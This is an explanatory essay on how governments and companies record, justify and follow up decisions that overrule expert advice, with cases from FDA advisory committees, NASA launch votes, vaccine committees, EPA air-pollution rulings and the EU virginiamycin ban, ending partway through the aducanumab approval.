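# How Organisations Should Record and Answer Expert Advice They Choose to Overrule

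## What it means to overrule expert advice

Governments, companies and public agencies often ask experts whether something is safe before they approve, launch or sell it. Usually the experts make a recommendation and someone else decides. An override is a decision that goes against all or part of that recommendation. For example, a drug regulator may approve a medicine that its advisers opposed, or refuse one that they supported. Overrides are usually lawful and sometimes right, but organisations do not reliably record what the experts advised, why the decision-maker departed from it, and how things turned out.

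### Advising and deciding

An adviser answers a question. A decision-maker takes an action and answers for the consequences.

US federal law explicitly separates advising from deciding. *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees* (Daval and Kesselheim, 2023) recounts that Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 because it worried that committees of outsiders had multiplied since the Second World War and were improperly influencing regulation. Under the text now in force, *Federal Advisory Committees* (US Congress, 2022), the function of these committees "should be advisory only". Unless a statute or a presidential directive provides otherwise, only the President or a federal officer may decide what to do about a matter on which a committee has reported. Congress can give a particular committee the power to decide, but the committee's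 charter must then specify the authority for it. Otherwise, even a unanimous recommendation is not legally binding.

The usual justification for overruling expert advice is accountability. Voters can remove a government, and a legislature can summon the head of an agency, but nobody elects an advisory committee. Under the UK government's *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010), advisers should respect the "democratic mandate" of ministers and recognise that science is only part of the evidence ministers must consider. Grant and Blick, in *System designed for spending decisions should apply more widely*, hold that politicians should answer for a policy even when it follows the science, and they worry about politicians using advisers as "human shields". An official who claims only to have followed the experts has still made a decision, but the claim makes that harder to see.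 The Institute for Government's *Science advice in a crisis* (2020) lists the blurring of policy decisions and expert advice among the problems that inquiries identified after earlier British emergencies, from mad cow disease to swine flu, and that recurred with Covid-19.

The 1972 Act requires much less of the official who receives advice than of the committee that gives it. The committee must keep detailed minutes, which its chair certifies, and the public may inspect its papers. If a committee advises the President and submits a public report, the President or a delegate has a year to send Congress either proposals for action or "reasons for inaction". The Act places no matching duty on an agency that receives a committee's advice. Other statutes impose one on some agencies, but under this Act alone an agency can reject its advisers' recommendation without giving reasons.

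### The bodies involved

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has 34 standing advisory committees. Their members, mostly physicians, statisticians and other specialists from outside the agency, discuss the evidence on a drug or device in public and usually vote on questions written by FDA staff. The agency does not have to follow the vote. *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel* (Fidler, 2026) reported that in July 2026 outside experts concluded that the company Capricor had not proved the benefits of a cell therapy for heart disease in Duchenne muscular dystrophy. *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy* (Wu, 2026) reported that the FDA turned the therapy down in November, citing what it called "serious data integrity violations". This was not an override, because the FDA's decision was in line with the panel's conclusion, although its stated reason was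 different.

For votes on human drugs between 2010 and 2021, Daval and Kesselheim found that the FDA's action matched its advisory committee's vote 88% of the time. A year after the vote, the agency looked more cautious than its committees. It had not approved 22 of the 149 new drugs they favoured, and had approved 8 of the 66 they opposed. By 2022 only 5 of the favoured drugs remained unapproved, so many of the apparent refusals were delays. By then, 20 drugs had reached the market after only negative votes. Some of these approvals may not have been overrides, because approval after a negative vote typically took around 700 days, long enough for new evidence to arrive that the committee never saw.

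In the US government, an inspector general heads an independent office that audits and investigates an agency and recommends corrections. The agency's managers decide whether to adopt them and may formally state that they disagree.

A company's board of directors oversees its management and normally receives advice from executives, lawyers, auditors and technical specialists before it votes.

An external reviewer of AI models is an outside organisation to which an AI developer gives access to its models or safety documents so that the reviewer can assess them. Unless a contract or a law provides otherwise, the developer remains free to act against the findings. The decisions at stake are of several kinds, and advice about one may not carry over to another:

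- use of a model inside the company that built it;
- access for selected users;
- general release to the public;
- publication of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone with suitable hardware run it.

Advice against publishing a model's weights is most useful before release, because the developer cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. If the developer hosts the model itself instead, it can still restrict or withdraw the model later.

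### Three grounds for an override

A decision-maker may read the evidence differently from the advisers, tolerate a different level of risk, or weigh matters that nobody asked the advisers about. The reason for overruling them determines what they can sensibly say in reply.

Advisers have most to contribute when the disagreement is about evidence. In May 2025 the FDA's committee on cancer drugs considered Zusduri, a mitomycin solution that doctors put into the bladder to treat a low-grade cancer without surgery. The company's main study was a single-arm trial, in which every patient receives the drug and none serve as a comparison group. FDA staff highlighted this design in their slides for the meeting. The committee voted 5 to 4 against the drug's balance of benefit and risk. Fierce Pharma's *UroGen's Zusduri wins FDA's blessing as first therapy* reports that the chance to spare patients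 surgery swayed some members, while the lack of a randomised study troubled others. OncLive's *FDA Approval of Intravesical Mitomycin in NMIBC Follows ODAC Debate* gives a similar account. On 12 June the agency approved the drug, citing the same trial, of 240 adults, as the basis for its efficacy (FDA, 2025).

That looks like a different reading of the same evidence, although a vote on benefit and risk always includes some judgement about acceptable risk. A narrower question makes it easier to separate the reading of the evidence from that judgement. With eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, the FDA asked its advisers whether the company had substantial evidence that the drug raised a muscle protein enough to make clinical benefit reasonably likely. They voted 8 to 5 that it had not, and the agency approved the drug in 2016. A more notorious case is the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab,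 which the FDA approved in 2021 although no committee member had voted in its favour.

Tolerance of risk is a different matter, and NASA's launch votes of June 2006 are an unusually well documented example. NASA's head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, voted "no go" on a launch of the space shuttle Discovery because small foam ramps on its fuel tank might break away. Three years earlier, a piece of insulating foam from a fuel tank had fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia. *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006) reports that NASA's engineers had classed the ramps as "probable/catastrophic", meaning they thought catastrophic damage was probable over 100 or so flights with that design, and that NASA planned about 17 more flights.

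The administrator, Michael Griffin, chose to launch. Kelly (2006), in *NASA Chief Michael Griffin's STS-121 Flight Rationale Explained*, records his reasoning that foam damage would not stop the crew from reaching orbit, where they could attempt repairs or wait in the space station for rescue. On this reasoning, the risk fell on the vehicle and the shuttle programme, and Griffin accepted it because the shuttles were due to retire in 2010 and the station was unfinished. O'Connor and Scolese accepted the point about the crew and did not appeal. The head of the agency should decide how much hardware and how much of a programme to risk for a deadline, and engineers have no special authority over that decision. They do have authority over the risk estimate behind it, and here the case is less clear because Griffin also doubted that the ramps belonged in so severe a category. His rationale also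 had a weakness, since a rescue shuttle would have flown with the same ramps, and O'Connor conceded that launching it would be a tough call.

Sometimes a decision depends on considerations outside the advisers' remit. In September 2021 the JCVI, the committee that advises the UK's governments on vaccination, found that the health benefits of Covid-19 vaccination for healthy 12- to 15-year-olds were only marginally greater than the known potential harms, too small a margin to support vaccinating all of them. It said that wider effects, including those on education, were outside its remit, and suggested that ministers consult the Chief Medical Officers, the senior government doctors of the four nations. UK health ministers (2021) did so. *Universal vaccination of children and young people aged 12 to 15 years* (UK Chief Medical Officers, 2021) accepted the committee's figures. It also considered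 the harm that disrupted schooling does to children, weighed this against the risk of interfering with other school vaccinations, and recommended offering a first dose to the whole age group. "Override" is a slightly loose description, since the committee had itself proposed this route, but the case clearly shows how a decision can depart from advice on wider grounds while leaving the technical finding unchanged and making the added considerations visible to anyone.

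Decisions to overrule advice often rest on more than one of these grounds. Also in September 2021, Rochelle Walensky, director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), recommended Covid-19 boosters for health workers and others in high-risk jobs, against the view of the agency's vaccine committee. NY1's *CDC director Rochelle Walensky defends decision to partially split with advisers* (2021) quotes her on the need to act in an uncertain environment, which concerns evidence and risk, and on not worsening racial and ethnic inequities, which concerns fairness. She also insisted that she had not "overruled" the committee, but *CDC director overrules panel to offer COVID booster shots* (Neergaard and Stobbe, 2021) used that word for the same decision. A duty to explain overrides is weak if officials may judge for themselves whether they have overruled advice, so it is better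 to compare the decision with the recommendation.

### What a record is for

The first use of a record is to improve the decision while there is still time to change it, because people can only point out flaws in reasons they know about. Griffin told reporters that he explained his rationale to people so that he would hear about any flaws in it.

A record also lets people learn from the decision afterwards, provided that it preserves what each side expected. People can learn little about rare events from results alone. Suppose that "probable" in NASA's classification had meant a 50% chance of catastrophe over 100 flights, with equal risk on each. The risk would then have been about 0.7% per flight and about 11% over the 17 remaining flights. Both the engineers and the administrator would have expected any one flight to land safely, so a safe landing would have been almost no evidence of who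 had judged the risk better. A reviewer who knows only the vote and the landing will probably credit whoever was lucky. With the original estimates, the reviewer can compare what each side expected with later foam losses, near misses and tests.

To be accountable, an organisation that overrules advice must give reasons that outsiders can read. The UK government principles commit ministers to explaining their decisions publicly, particularly when these depart from scientific advice, and to representing the evidence accurately when they do so. The Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Principles on the treatment of independent scientific advice provided to government* (2009) likewise said that ministers have the right to reject a committee's recommendation but should publish their reasons. Practice falls short of this. Daval and Kesselheim observe that the FDA does not routinely explain how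 it responds to its committees' advice, and they found no explanation of the 2021 booster decision in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

Overruling advice also affects the adviser, who may have worked for little reward and whose name will be attached to the decision whatever happens. The British Ecological Society's *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government* notes that officials drafted the British principles after the dismissal of David Nutt, who chaired the government's advisory council on drug misuse. The principles bar the government from criticising or rejecting advice before it is published, and a minister inclined to reject a committee's advice should normally meet its chair first. An accurate record also protects advisers from being blamed later for a choice they opposed.

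These purposes can conflict. People may write less frankly when they expect publication, and a rationale that lawyers have prepared for a future lawsuit is unlikely to include the doubts that would be most useful to a later reviewer. An emergency may not leave time for a thorough exchange with the adviser. Secrecy can be legitimate, and the 1972 Act sensibly allows an agency head to close part of a committee meeting but requires written reasons for doing so.

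Even a candid record can mislead readers. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* reports that O'Connor voted "no go" partly to make sure the decision went up to Griffin. That was a proper use of the vote inside NASA, but to the public it looked as though the head of safety had declared a launch unacceptable and then accepted it. O'Connor had to acknowledge this problem of perception.

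No single document will serve all of these readers equally well. The work does have a natural order, however, because most steps depend on an earlier one:

1. Fix the advice. The advisers' recommendation goes into the record in their own words before the decision, so that nobody can soften it afterwards.
2. Give reasons. The decision-maker states which recommendation the decision departs from, and on which ground.
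3. Record dissent. Participants who disagree can put their names and their reasons beside the decision.
4. Answer the adviser. The advisers see the reasons and can correct a misreading, ideally before the decision takes effect.
5. Publish. Outsiders get as much of the record as confidentiality permits, with an explanation for what is missing.
6. Follow up. On a date set in advance, someone checks what happened against what each side expected.

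## Fixing the advice in the record before the decision

People can identify an override only if they know both what was recommended and what was decided. The decision usually leaves a trace, such as a licence or a product on sale, but the advice may not. If advisers voiced "some concerns" at a meeting and the organisation went ahead, its managers can later say they dealt with the concerns and the advisers can say they gave a warning, with no document to show who is right.

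Writing the advice down after the decision does not help much, because the writer already knows which version would be convenient. The wording also has to be definite enough for an outsider to check whether the decision followed it. "Approval should wait for the results of the current trial" is definite enough, while "The committee has reservations about the data" is compatible with almost any decision.

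The FDA does better than most organisations at putting expert advice on record before a decision. Its advisory committees vote in public on written questions before the agency acts, so researchers can count how often it overrules them, although different researchers have reached quite different totals.

### How the FDA asks

FDA staff typically ask an advisory committee about a product's efficacy, its safety and the balance of benefit and risk. Committee members get briefing documents from both the agency and the company, then usually spend a day on presentations, questions and discussion before they vote. The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008), which is non-binding guidance, recommends that questions have few qualifiers, not be leading, and avoid double negatives. Officials should clarify a question's meaning before the vote, and nobody should discuss the meaning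 while members are voting. If confusion emerges afterwards, the chair or the responsible FDA official may reword the question and hold another vote. A chair who wants a vote on something the FDA did not ask should first check with its officials.

Whoever writes the question for an advisory committee largely determines what advice it can give. In July 2026 a committee considered RP1, a melanoma treatment from the company Replimune that the FDA had twice rejected. According to *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel* (Gardner, 2026), the members voted 10 to 3 that the main study's efficacy results were "evaluable and clinically meaningful", against the arguments of FDA scientists. Like the eteplirsen question, this one covered only evidence of efficacy, so a member could answer yes and still oppose approval on safety grounds. If the FDA refused approval, it would not strictly contradict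 the vote, although most people would call the refusal an override.

Committee members notice differences in how a question is worded. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* (Greenberg, Hopen and colleagues, 2025) examines transcripts of the cancer drug committee's votes from 2008 to 2022. Members expressed difficulty in about 4% of votes on whether the FDA should approve a drug. The estimated rate was about 5 percentage points higher when the question was about benefit and risk, and about 15 points higher when it was about withdrawing or keeping an approved use. One member believed that a drug worked and deserved approval, but struggled because the question was whether its benefits outweighed its risks.

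Some meetings produce no vote. The FDA does not usually ask for one on the design of a clinical trial or the drafting of guidance. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, found that 82 of 409 meetings on human drugs between 2010 and 2021 involved no vote on a regulatory action. The discussion may have been very useful to the agency, but a later reader cannot score it against a decision.

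When a committee votes, someone reads each member's name and choice into the public record. The FDA rejects secret ballots because it wants each expert's opinion to be identifiable. Members can then explain their votes, and those on the cancer committee did so 97% of the time. The minutes, which FDA staff write, give the meeting's purpose, the questions and the result. A reader who wants the members' reasons needs the verbatim transcript, in which one member, for example, described a decision as "51-49 in my head".

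### Voting in turn and voting at once

Until 2007, the chair of an FDA advisory committee called on members one at a time to announce and explain their votes, so late voters knew what most of their colleagues thought. The FDA worried that a run of identical votes, cast before a passionate audience, might sway those still to vote. Committees changed the practice on 1 August 2007, according to the transcripts examined for *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016. Members now vote at the same time, usually by pressing a button, and give their reasons after the tally is announced.

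Economists call this herding: people set aside their own assessment because others have already chosen differently. Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the change of procedure to estimate how common it was. In their model, about half of the panellists were willing to vote against their own view if earlier votes pointed the other way, but only about 9% of sequential votes were herd votes. The second figure is lower because a willingness to follow others changes a vote only when the others disagree. Temporary members, whom the FDA brings in for particular meetings, were more prone to herding than standing members.

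After the switch, the share of questions with a unanimous result fell from about 45% to 26%, or to 32% after adjusting for the product, the committee's membership and the type of question. Less herding could explain the fall, but *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* suggests another explanation, that members have more reason to question their colleagues during the discussion if they will not hear their votes before casting their own. The study measured the breadth of each discussion by the spread of meanings among the words used, and found that broader discussion accounted for slightly over half of the fall in unanimity. Members also put more of their questions to one another, and speaking time became more equal.

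It is harder to show that the recommendations got better. Companies or the FDA later withdrew 6 of the 70 committee-supported, FDA-approved drugs from the period of sequential voting, and 5 of the 145 from the period after it. These numbers are small, and the raw counts don't adjust for the extra years in which the older drugs could be withdrawn. There was also no comparison group, because all committees switched at once.

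Simultaneous voting also doesn't change the order in which members speak. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined split votes on heart devices from 1997 to 2005 and found that members assigned to speak later were more often in the minority, even when everyone voted at the same time. Simple herding would predict the opposite, although a sample of split votes excludes any meeting where herding made the vote unanimous. An organisation that wants independent judgements could ask each adviser for a short written view before the discussion and record it alongside the final vote.

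### How often the FDA departs from the advice

Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, found that the FDA went against its committees' advice after 22% of voting meetings, usually because it was more cautious than they were. In data from Daval and colleagues, the figure was 12%, and the agency was usually less cautious.

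| | Zhang and colleagues | Daval and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2008 to 2015 | 2010 to 2021 |
| Products | Drugs and devices | Human drugs |
| Date for judging the FDA's action | One year after the vote | 30 November 2022 |
| Votes compared with an action | 376 | 298 |
| Departures from the advice | 83 (22%) | 36 (12%) |
| FDA more cautious | 62 | 10 |
| FDA less cautious | 21 | 26 |

The breakdown for Zhang and colleagues comes from Brennan's *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (2019). The last two rows for Daval and colleagues add up their separate results for new drugs, new uses, safety measures and withdrawals.

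Most of the difference in direction comes from the date at which agreement is judged. At one year, a delayed approval counts as a refusal. In the 2019 study, the FDA had not approved 48 new products despite favourable votes, but it later approved 29 of them. Counting those 29 as agreement would cut the departure rate from 22% to about 14%. But a later date also includes more approvals after negative votes. In Daval and colleagues' data on new drugs, agreement with positive votes had risen to 97% (142 of 147) by November 2022, while agreement with negative votes had fallen to 67% (40 of 60). Overall agreement rose only from 86% to 88% because the two shifts nearly cancelled out.

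So the date does not explain why one total is nearly double the other. Even at one year, the FDA had departed from about 21% of votes on new products in the 2019 study and 14% of votes on new drugs in the 2023 study. Including devices may account for some of this difference. The period probably matters less, since agreement was fairly steady across the years Daval and colleagues covered. Votes on safety measures, such as new warnings on a label, add a little to the difference. The FDA departed from 13 of 27 such votes in the 2019 study and 3 of 26 in the 2023 study, but without them the 2019 study's overall rate would still be 20%.

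The rest may come from how researchers turn a day's discussion into a single yes or no. Zhang's team chose one question per meeting, and Zhang told Brennan that this misses any hesitation members expressed. Daval and colleagues preferred a question about overall approval where there was one, but treated a committee as favourable if it supported any use of the drug in any of several votes. They left out ties, while *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* counted every tie as a disagreement. If the FDA asked committees for one explicit recommendation per decision, researchers would not have to make these choices.

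Of the FDA's departures, 75% were on the cautious side, mainly because committees voted favourably more than twice as often as unfavourably. MedCity News (2019) reported that the agency departed from favourable and unfavourable recommendations at similar rates, 23% and 19%. "Cautious" is also not quite the right word, because in 12 of the 13 departures on safety the agency did not adopt a protective measure within a year. A passage from the study quoted by BioWorld suggests that the FDA has a higher threshold than its committees for taking any new action under uncertainty, whether an approval or a warning. Departures were also more common when the committee was divided.

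The later figures may have a less comfortable explanation. *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says* (Craven, 2023) describes a commentary in which the health policy researcher Genevieve Kanter argued that the FDA's real question to its committees seems to be what is preventing a drug's approval right now. Kanter thought this acceptable if the public wants faster access and will bear the risk, but deeply concerning if it reflects the industry's influence. The data cannot show which is the case, or how many late approvals rested on new evidence. New evidence can change advisers' minds. The FDA went back to a committee about eight drugs, and six got a favourable vote after an unfavourable one. But it presumably chose cases that had improved, and it did not ask again about most of the drugs it approved after a negative vote.

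The investment bank Jefferies found that the FDA went against its advisory committees' votes in three of seven decisions in 2025, compared with a rate of 16% from 2020 to 2024, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. The FDA approved the bladder cancer drug Zusduri and GSK's cancer drug Blenrep after negative votes, and rejected Seikagaku's SI-6603 after a positive one. Seven decisions are too few to establish a change of policy. If the underlying rate were still 16%, three or more departures in seven decisions would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

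### Not asking

An agency cannot overrule advice it never asked for. Daval and colleagues counted 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021, and meetings with votes on new drugs fell from 26 to 8. The actual drop was even steeper, because the researchers counted one 2021 session with six votes as six meetings. *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022) reports related research which found that a committee had reviewed 59% of the drugs the FDA approved in 2011 and 6% of those it approved in 2021. An 88% rate of agreement is much less reassuring if it covers a shrinking share of decisions.

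The FDA's motive is unclear. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier research, interprets the decline as strategic, a way for the agency to avoid a second meeting before a controversial reversal. Daval and colleagues also mention the cost of meetings, greater selectivity, reliance on other sources of advice, and the pandemic, though the FDA did meet online. In one awkward example they give, the vaccine committee declined to endorse a third dose of Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine for the general population, and a few months later the FDA authorised it without reconvening the committee.

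In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, spoke of abandoning committee meetings on individual drugs as redundant and laborious. He later appeared to retreat, and resigned in November, but BioSpace noted that all seven of the year's meetings had been held in the earlier part of the year. That summer the agency had also tried "expert panels", one on antidepressants in pregnancy and one on hormone therapy for menopause, which critics called one-sided. An organisation can also avoid an override by choosing advisers who already agree with it, and this is harder to detect because advice does exist.

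The FDA was using its advisory committees again by the summer of 2026. In June, according to *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel* (Alvarado, 2026), one committee unanimously backed a vaccine that the agency had declined to review earlier in the year. In July the committee on cell and gene therapies voted on the Capricor and Replimune products in a single week. Another committee considered peptides, short chains of amino acids, that pharmacies wanted to compound. The vote on two of them was 8 to 6 in favour, with one abstention, according to RAPS's *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides*. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reported that the panel narrowly backed four in total, despite a lack of substantive evidence of benefit or safety. Any tally would count following such advice as agreement, but that would not make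 the decision a good one. At the end of September the FDA (2026) called its committees a "cornerstone" of regulation and began a nationwide search for members.

None of this lets an outsider tell when the FDA should have consulted a committee. The researchers in Craven's 2022 report wanted the agency to publish criteria for referring a drug to a committee, so that the public could compare each choice with a standard set beforehand. Other organisations could likewise list the decisions that require advice and have the decision-maker sign and date a reason whenever a decision goes ahead without it.

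### What to write down

The FDA's experience suggests seven fields for each recommendation.

| Field | What to enter | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | One identifier for each recommendation | A general reply to "the committee's concerns" skips one of them |
| Addressee | The person or body with authority to act | Everyone assumes that someone else will answer |
| Exact action | What to do or avoid, and any condition for changing course | Readers cannot tell compliance from refusal |
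| Evidence | The data and documents the advisers saw, with versions | Nobody can tell whether the decision-maker knew more |
| Confidence | How sure each adviser is, beside the count of votes | A close vote looks like general doubt, and a unanimous one like certainty |
| Severity | The harm the advisers expect if the organisation does otherwise | Minor and grave warnings look alike |
| Date | When the advisers settled the text and when the addressee received it | Nobody can show that the advice came first |

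Three cancer drugs show how much the exact action matters. For each, a committee voted that the FDA should delay or defer a decision until it had the results of further trials. The agency waited for the results before it granted the new use of pembrolizumab, so it followed the advice, though it did not consult the committee about the results. It approved olaparib and selinexor before the trials had reported, overriding the advice both times. If the committees had simply voted no, the record would not show this difference.

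The selinexor case also shows why the evidence field is useful. The committee voted 8 to 5 for delay. MedCity News reported that the FDA relied partly on confidential early data from the unfinished trial, supplied by the trial's independent monitoring board. This extra information may justify the override, but one committee member objected that the FDA should have waited to decide until the data were public.

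Confidence is the most debatable field. Greenberg and colleagues found signs of difficulty in only 9% of members' explanations and concluded that a yes-or-no vote usually captures what members think. They warned that a numerical scale could be harder to interpret. That objection is fair where a full transcript exists, but most organisations will not have one, and a number may then be the only record of doubt. The number should be the probability of something observable, such as a 30% chance that the next trial finds no benefit, because people use a score like "seven out of ten" in different ways and later events cannot prove it wrong.

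Severity needs its own field because an adviser can be nearly certain of a trivial harm or think a disaster unlikely but possible. If advisers revise any field after seeing new evidence, they should add a dated version and keep the old one.

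## Writing down the reasons for the decision

Once the advice is on file, a decision-maker who departs from it should answer the advisers. Most organisations let the drafter decide what form the answer takes, and it is often just a sentence saying that all views were carefully considered. Since 1977, Congress has required more of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which must explain when it departs from its scientific advisers on air pollution. Judges have repeatedly had to decide whether its explanations were good enough.

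### The duty to explain under the Clean Air Act

Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA sets national standards for common air pollutants. Primary standards protect health "with an adequate margin of safety", and secondary standards protect things like crops and visibility. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, a body of independent experts, reviews the standards every five years and recommends changes. The Administrator, who heads the EPA, decides what the standards will be.

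Section 307(d) of the Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Administrative proceedings and judicial review* (2015), requires the EPA to summarise the committee's relevant findings and recommendations when it proposes a limit. If the proposal "differs in any important respect" from a recommendation, the agency must explain why, and it must do so again in the final rule. It also may not base the rule on data left out of the public docket. Under a similar provision, the FDA could not have relied on confidential trial data when it approved the cancer drug selinexor.

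A court may strike down a rule for a procedural error only if there is a substantial likelihood that the rule would have been significantly different without the error. But a court can also overturn a rule for being arbitrary, and a poor answer to the advisers can help show that it is.

In 2006 the EPA kept its annual limit for fine particles, the soot and droplets that come mainly from combustion, at 15 micrograms per cubic metre, although its advisory committee had recommended 13 to 14. The committee relied partly on studies that linked short bursts of pollution to illness in places where the annual average was already below 15. The EPA did not dispute those findings, but replied that it thought short-term studies were more appropriate for setting its separate daily limit and long-term studies for setting the annual one.

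In *American Farm Bureau Federation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2009), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit rejected this reply. It found that the EPA had stated a preference without explaining why the short-term studies had no bearing on the annual limit. The agency had used such studies to set that limit in 1997. The committee had also explained that a daily limit would not be enough, because some cities have fairly dirty air all year but rarely exceed the daily limit of 35, so they would not have to act. The EPA predicted that cutting pollution on the worst days would improve ordinary days too, as in Philadelphia and Los Angeles, but the study it cited attributed the improvement in those cities to controls on other pollutants.

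The EPA first argued that its approach was consistent with the advice, but the D.C. Circuit compared the two and disagreed. In their brief, the agency's lawyers offered a new argument about the short-term studies. The judges refused to consider it because an agency must stand on the reasons it gave when it acted. They applied the same cut-off to the advisers, disregarding a letter the committee sent shortly after the Administrator signed the rule. The judges returned the annual limit to the EPA for reconsideration, and the agency later lowered it to 12.

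### Answering science with science

The EPA did better with ozone, largely because its advisers had been unclear. In 2006 a panel of 23 scientists unanimously recommended cutting the health limit from 0.08 parts per million to between 0.060 and 0.070. In 2008 the EPA set it at 0.075. States and health groups sued because they thought the new limit was too weak, and Mississippi and several industry groups sued because they thought it was too strict.

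The D.C. Circuit's decision in *State of Mississippi v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013) offers the most useful test for a written rationale. If the agency disputes its advisers' science, it must give a sound scientific reason. If it accepts the science but prefers a different pollution limit, it must explain its policy reasons. If it relies on uncertainty in the evidence, it must show why the evidence cannot support as much confidence as the advisers placed in it, because whether evidence is uncertain is itself a scientific question.

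The EPA's explanation only partly met that standard. The agency had good reasons to doubt the main laboratory evidence at 0.060. At most six of the thirty volunteers had lost a worrying amount of lung function, and one of the EPA's own advisers called the number of data points "pitiful". But its only stated reason for rejecting 0.070, the top of the panel's range, was a general decline in certainty below 0.075. The judges wrote that this would have been unacceptable if the panel had concluded that harm was likely at 0.070. The panel had never made clear whether it thought so, or only that a prudent regulator would leave a wider margin. The court treated the recommendation as a judgement about prudence, which is ultimately the Administrator's to make, and upheld the health limit.

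This reasoning is legally sound but creates an awkward incentive, because an agency can answer advice less thoroughly when the advice is ambiguous. The agency had seventeen months between the panel's first letter and the final rule, which was plenty of time to ask what the panel meant. An organisation that wants to make the right decision should ask its advisers to clarify ambiguous advice before it writes its reasons.

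The EPA did lose on the secondary ozone standard. Its advisers had recommended protecting plants with a limit on exposure over a whole growing season. The agency agreed that this was the most biologically relevant measure, but adopted the eight-hour health limit for plants instead. The court sent the standard back to the EPA because it had not adequately justified that limit as the protection that plants require.

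Well-explained reasons can also help a decision survive a change of leadership. In 2024 the EPA cut the annual limit for fine particles from 12 to 9. This was not an override, because 9 was within the range that most of its committee favoured. A new administration then asked the D.C. Circuit to throw out the agency's own rule, but the court refused in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). The judges found that the previous Administrator had adequately explained the change, citing new studies, the committee's unanimous view that 12 was too high, and a different weighing of the older evidence.

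All these cases set a low standard. The judges defer heavily to the agency on technical matters and check only whether it reasoned from the evidence to its conclusion, so a rationale can pass and still be wrong.

### Overriding advice in order to be more careful

A decision-maker who is more cautious than the advisers must give reasons too, and the leading European case concerns such a decision. In December 1998 the Council of the European Union banned several antibiotics that farmers fed to pigs and poultry to make them grow faster. One was virginiamycin, which European farmers had used for about 30 years. Officials feared that bacteria would become resistant to it and to related medicines for people. That summer, the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had concluded that the drug posed no immediate risk and that the data did not justify a ban. *Precautionary principle*, an article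 on the case law, recounts how Pfizer, then the world's only producer of virginiamycin, went to court to have the ban annulled.

In September 2002, the court now called the General Court ruled that the Council could disregard the committee's opinion but had to explain why. An institution that departs from such an opinion must address its specific findings and give reasons at a scientific level at least equal to that of the opinion. The Council met this standard, drawing on parts of the committee's own analysis and on reports from other expert bodies. According to the UN Environment Programme's case summary, the court rejected all of Pfizer's claims, including the claim that the institutions had failed in their duty to state reasons.

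Paskalev (2012), in *Taking Reasoning Seriously*, reads the judgment as a check on whether the institutions' conclusion followed from their evidence, which judges can make without deciding who is right about the science. Paskalev also explains how a cautious override can be consistent with accepting the advisers' findings. A careful scientist who lacks proof of an effect will usually presume that there is none. A regulator with the same evidence has to decide what to do in the meantime, and may reasonably act against a possible harm. "The committee found no proof of danger, and we agree, but we will not wait for proof" is a good reason, provided that the decision-maker also explains why waiting would be worse.

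In Paskalev's account, giving reasons also commits people to them. The European Food Safety Authority supported a genetically modified potato partly because it considered the antibiotics involved, to which the potato might spread resistance, unimportant in medicine. The World Health Organization then listed the same antibiotics as very important. The authority kept its conclusion and argued that its other reason, that resistance was very unlikely to spread, was sufficient on its own. Its credibility suffered badly, but without the written argument critics could not have seen which part had failed.

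### The aducanumab approval

The FDA's approval of aducanumab is the best-known modern override of scientific advice, and the agency published an unusual amount about its reasons. The drug, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen tested it in two identically designed trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, each with about 1,600 patients who had early symptoms. In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials because an interim analysis predicted they would fail.

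That October, Biogen announced that a fuller set of data had given different results. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose had declined 22% less than those on placebo, a difference of about 0.4 points on an 18-point scale. In ENGAGE, the high dose had done no better than placebo. Biogen attributed the discrepancy mainly to a protocol change during the trials that left fewer ENGAGE patients on the full dose for long enough. More than a third of patients on the high dose developed brain swelling, usually without symptoms.

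An FDA advisory committee met on 6 November 2020. Its members received a briefing document that the FDA and Biogen had written together, in which the agency's clinical reviewers were enthusiastic and its statistical reviewer was not. The committee voted on four questions.

| Question, in brief | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does EMERGE, viewed without regard to ENGAGE, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
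| Does a small earlier trial provide supportive evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence of an effect on the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Taking everything together, is it reasonable to treat EMERGE as the primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Nobody asked the committee whether to approve the drug, but its last vote left little doubt about its view of the evidence. Nobody asked it whether clearing amyloid was likely to help patients, either. Billy Dunn, who led the FDA's neuroscience office, told members that the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate, a laboratory measure that stands in for a benefit patients would notice.

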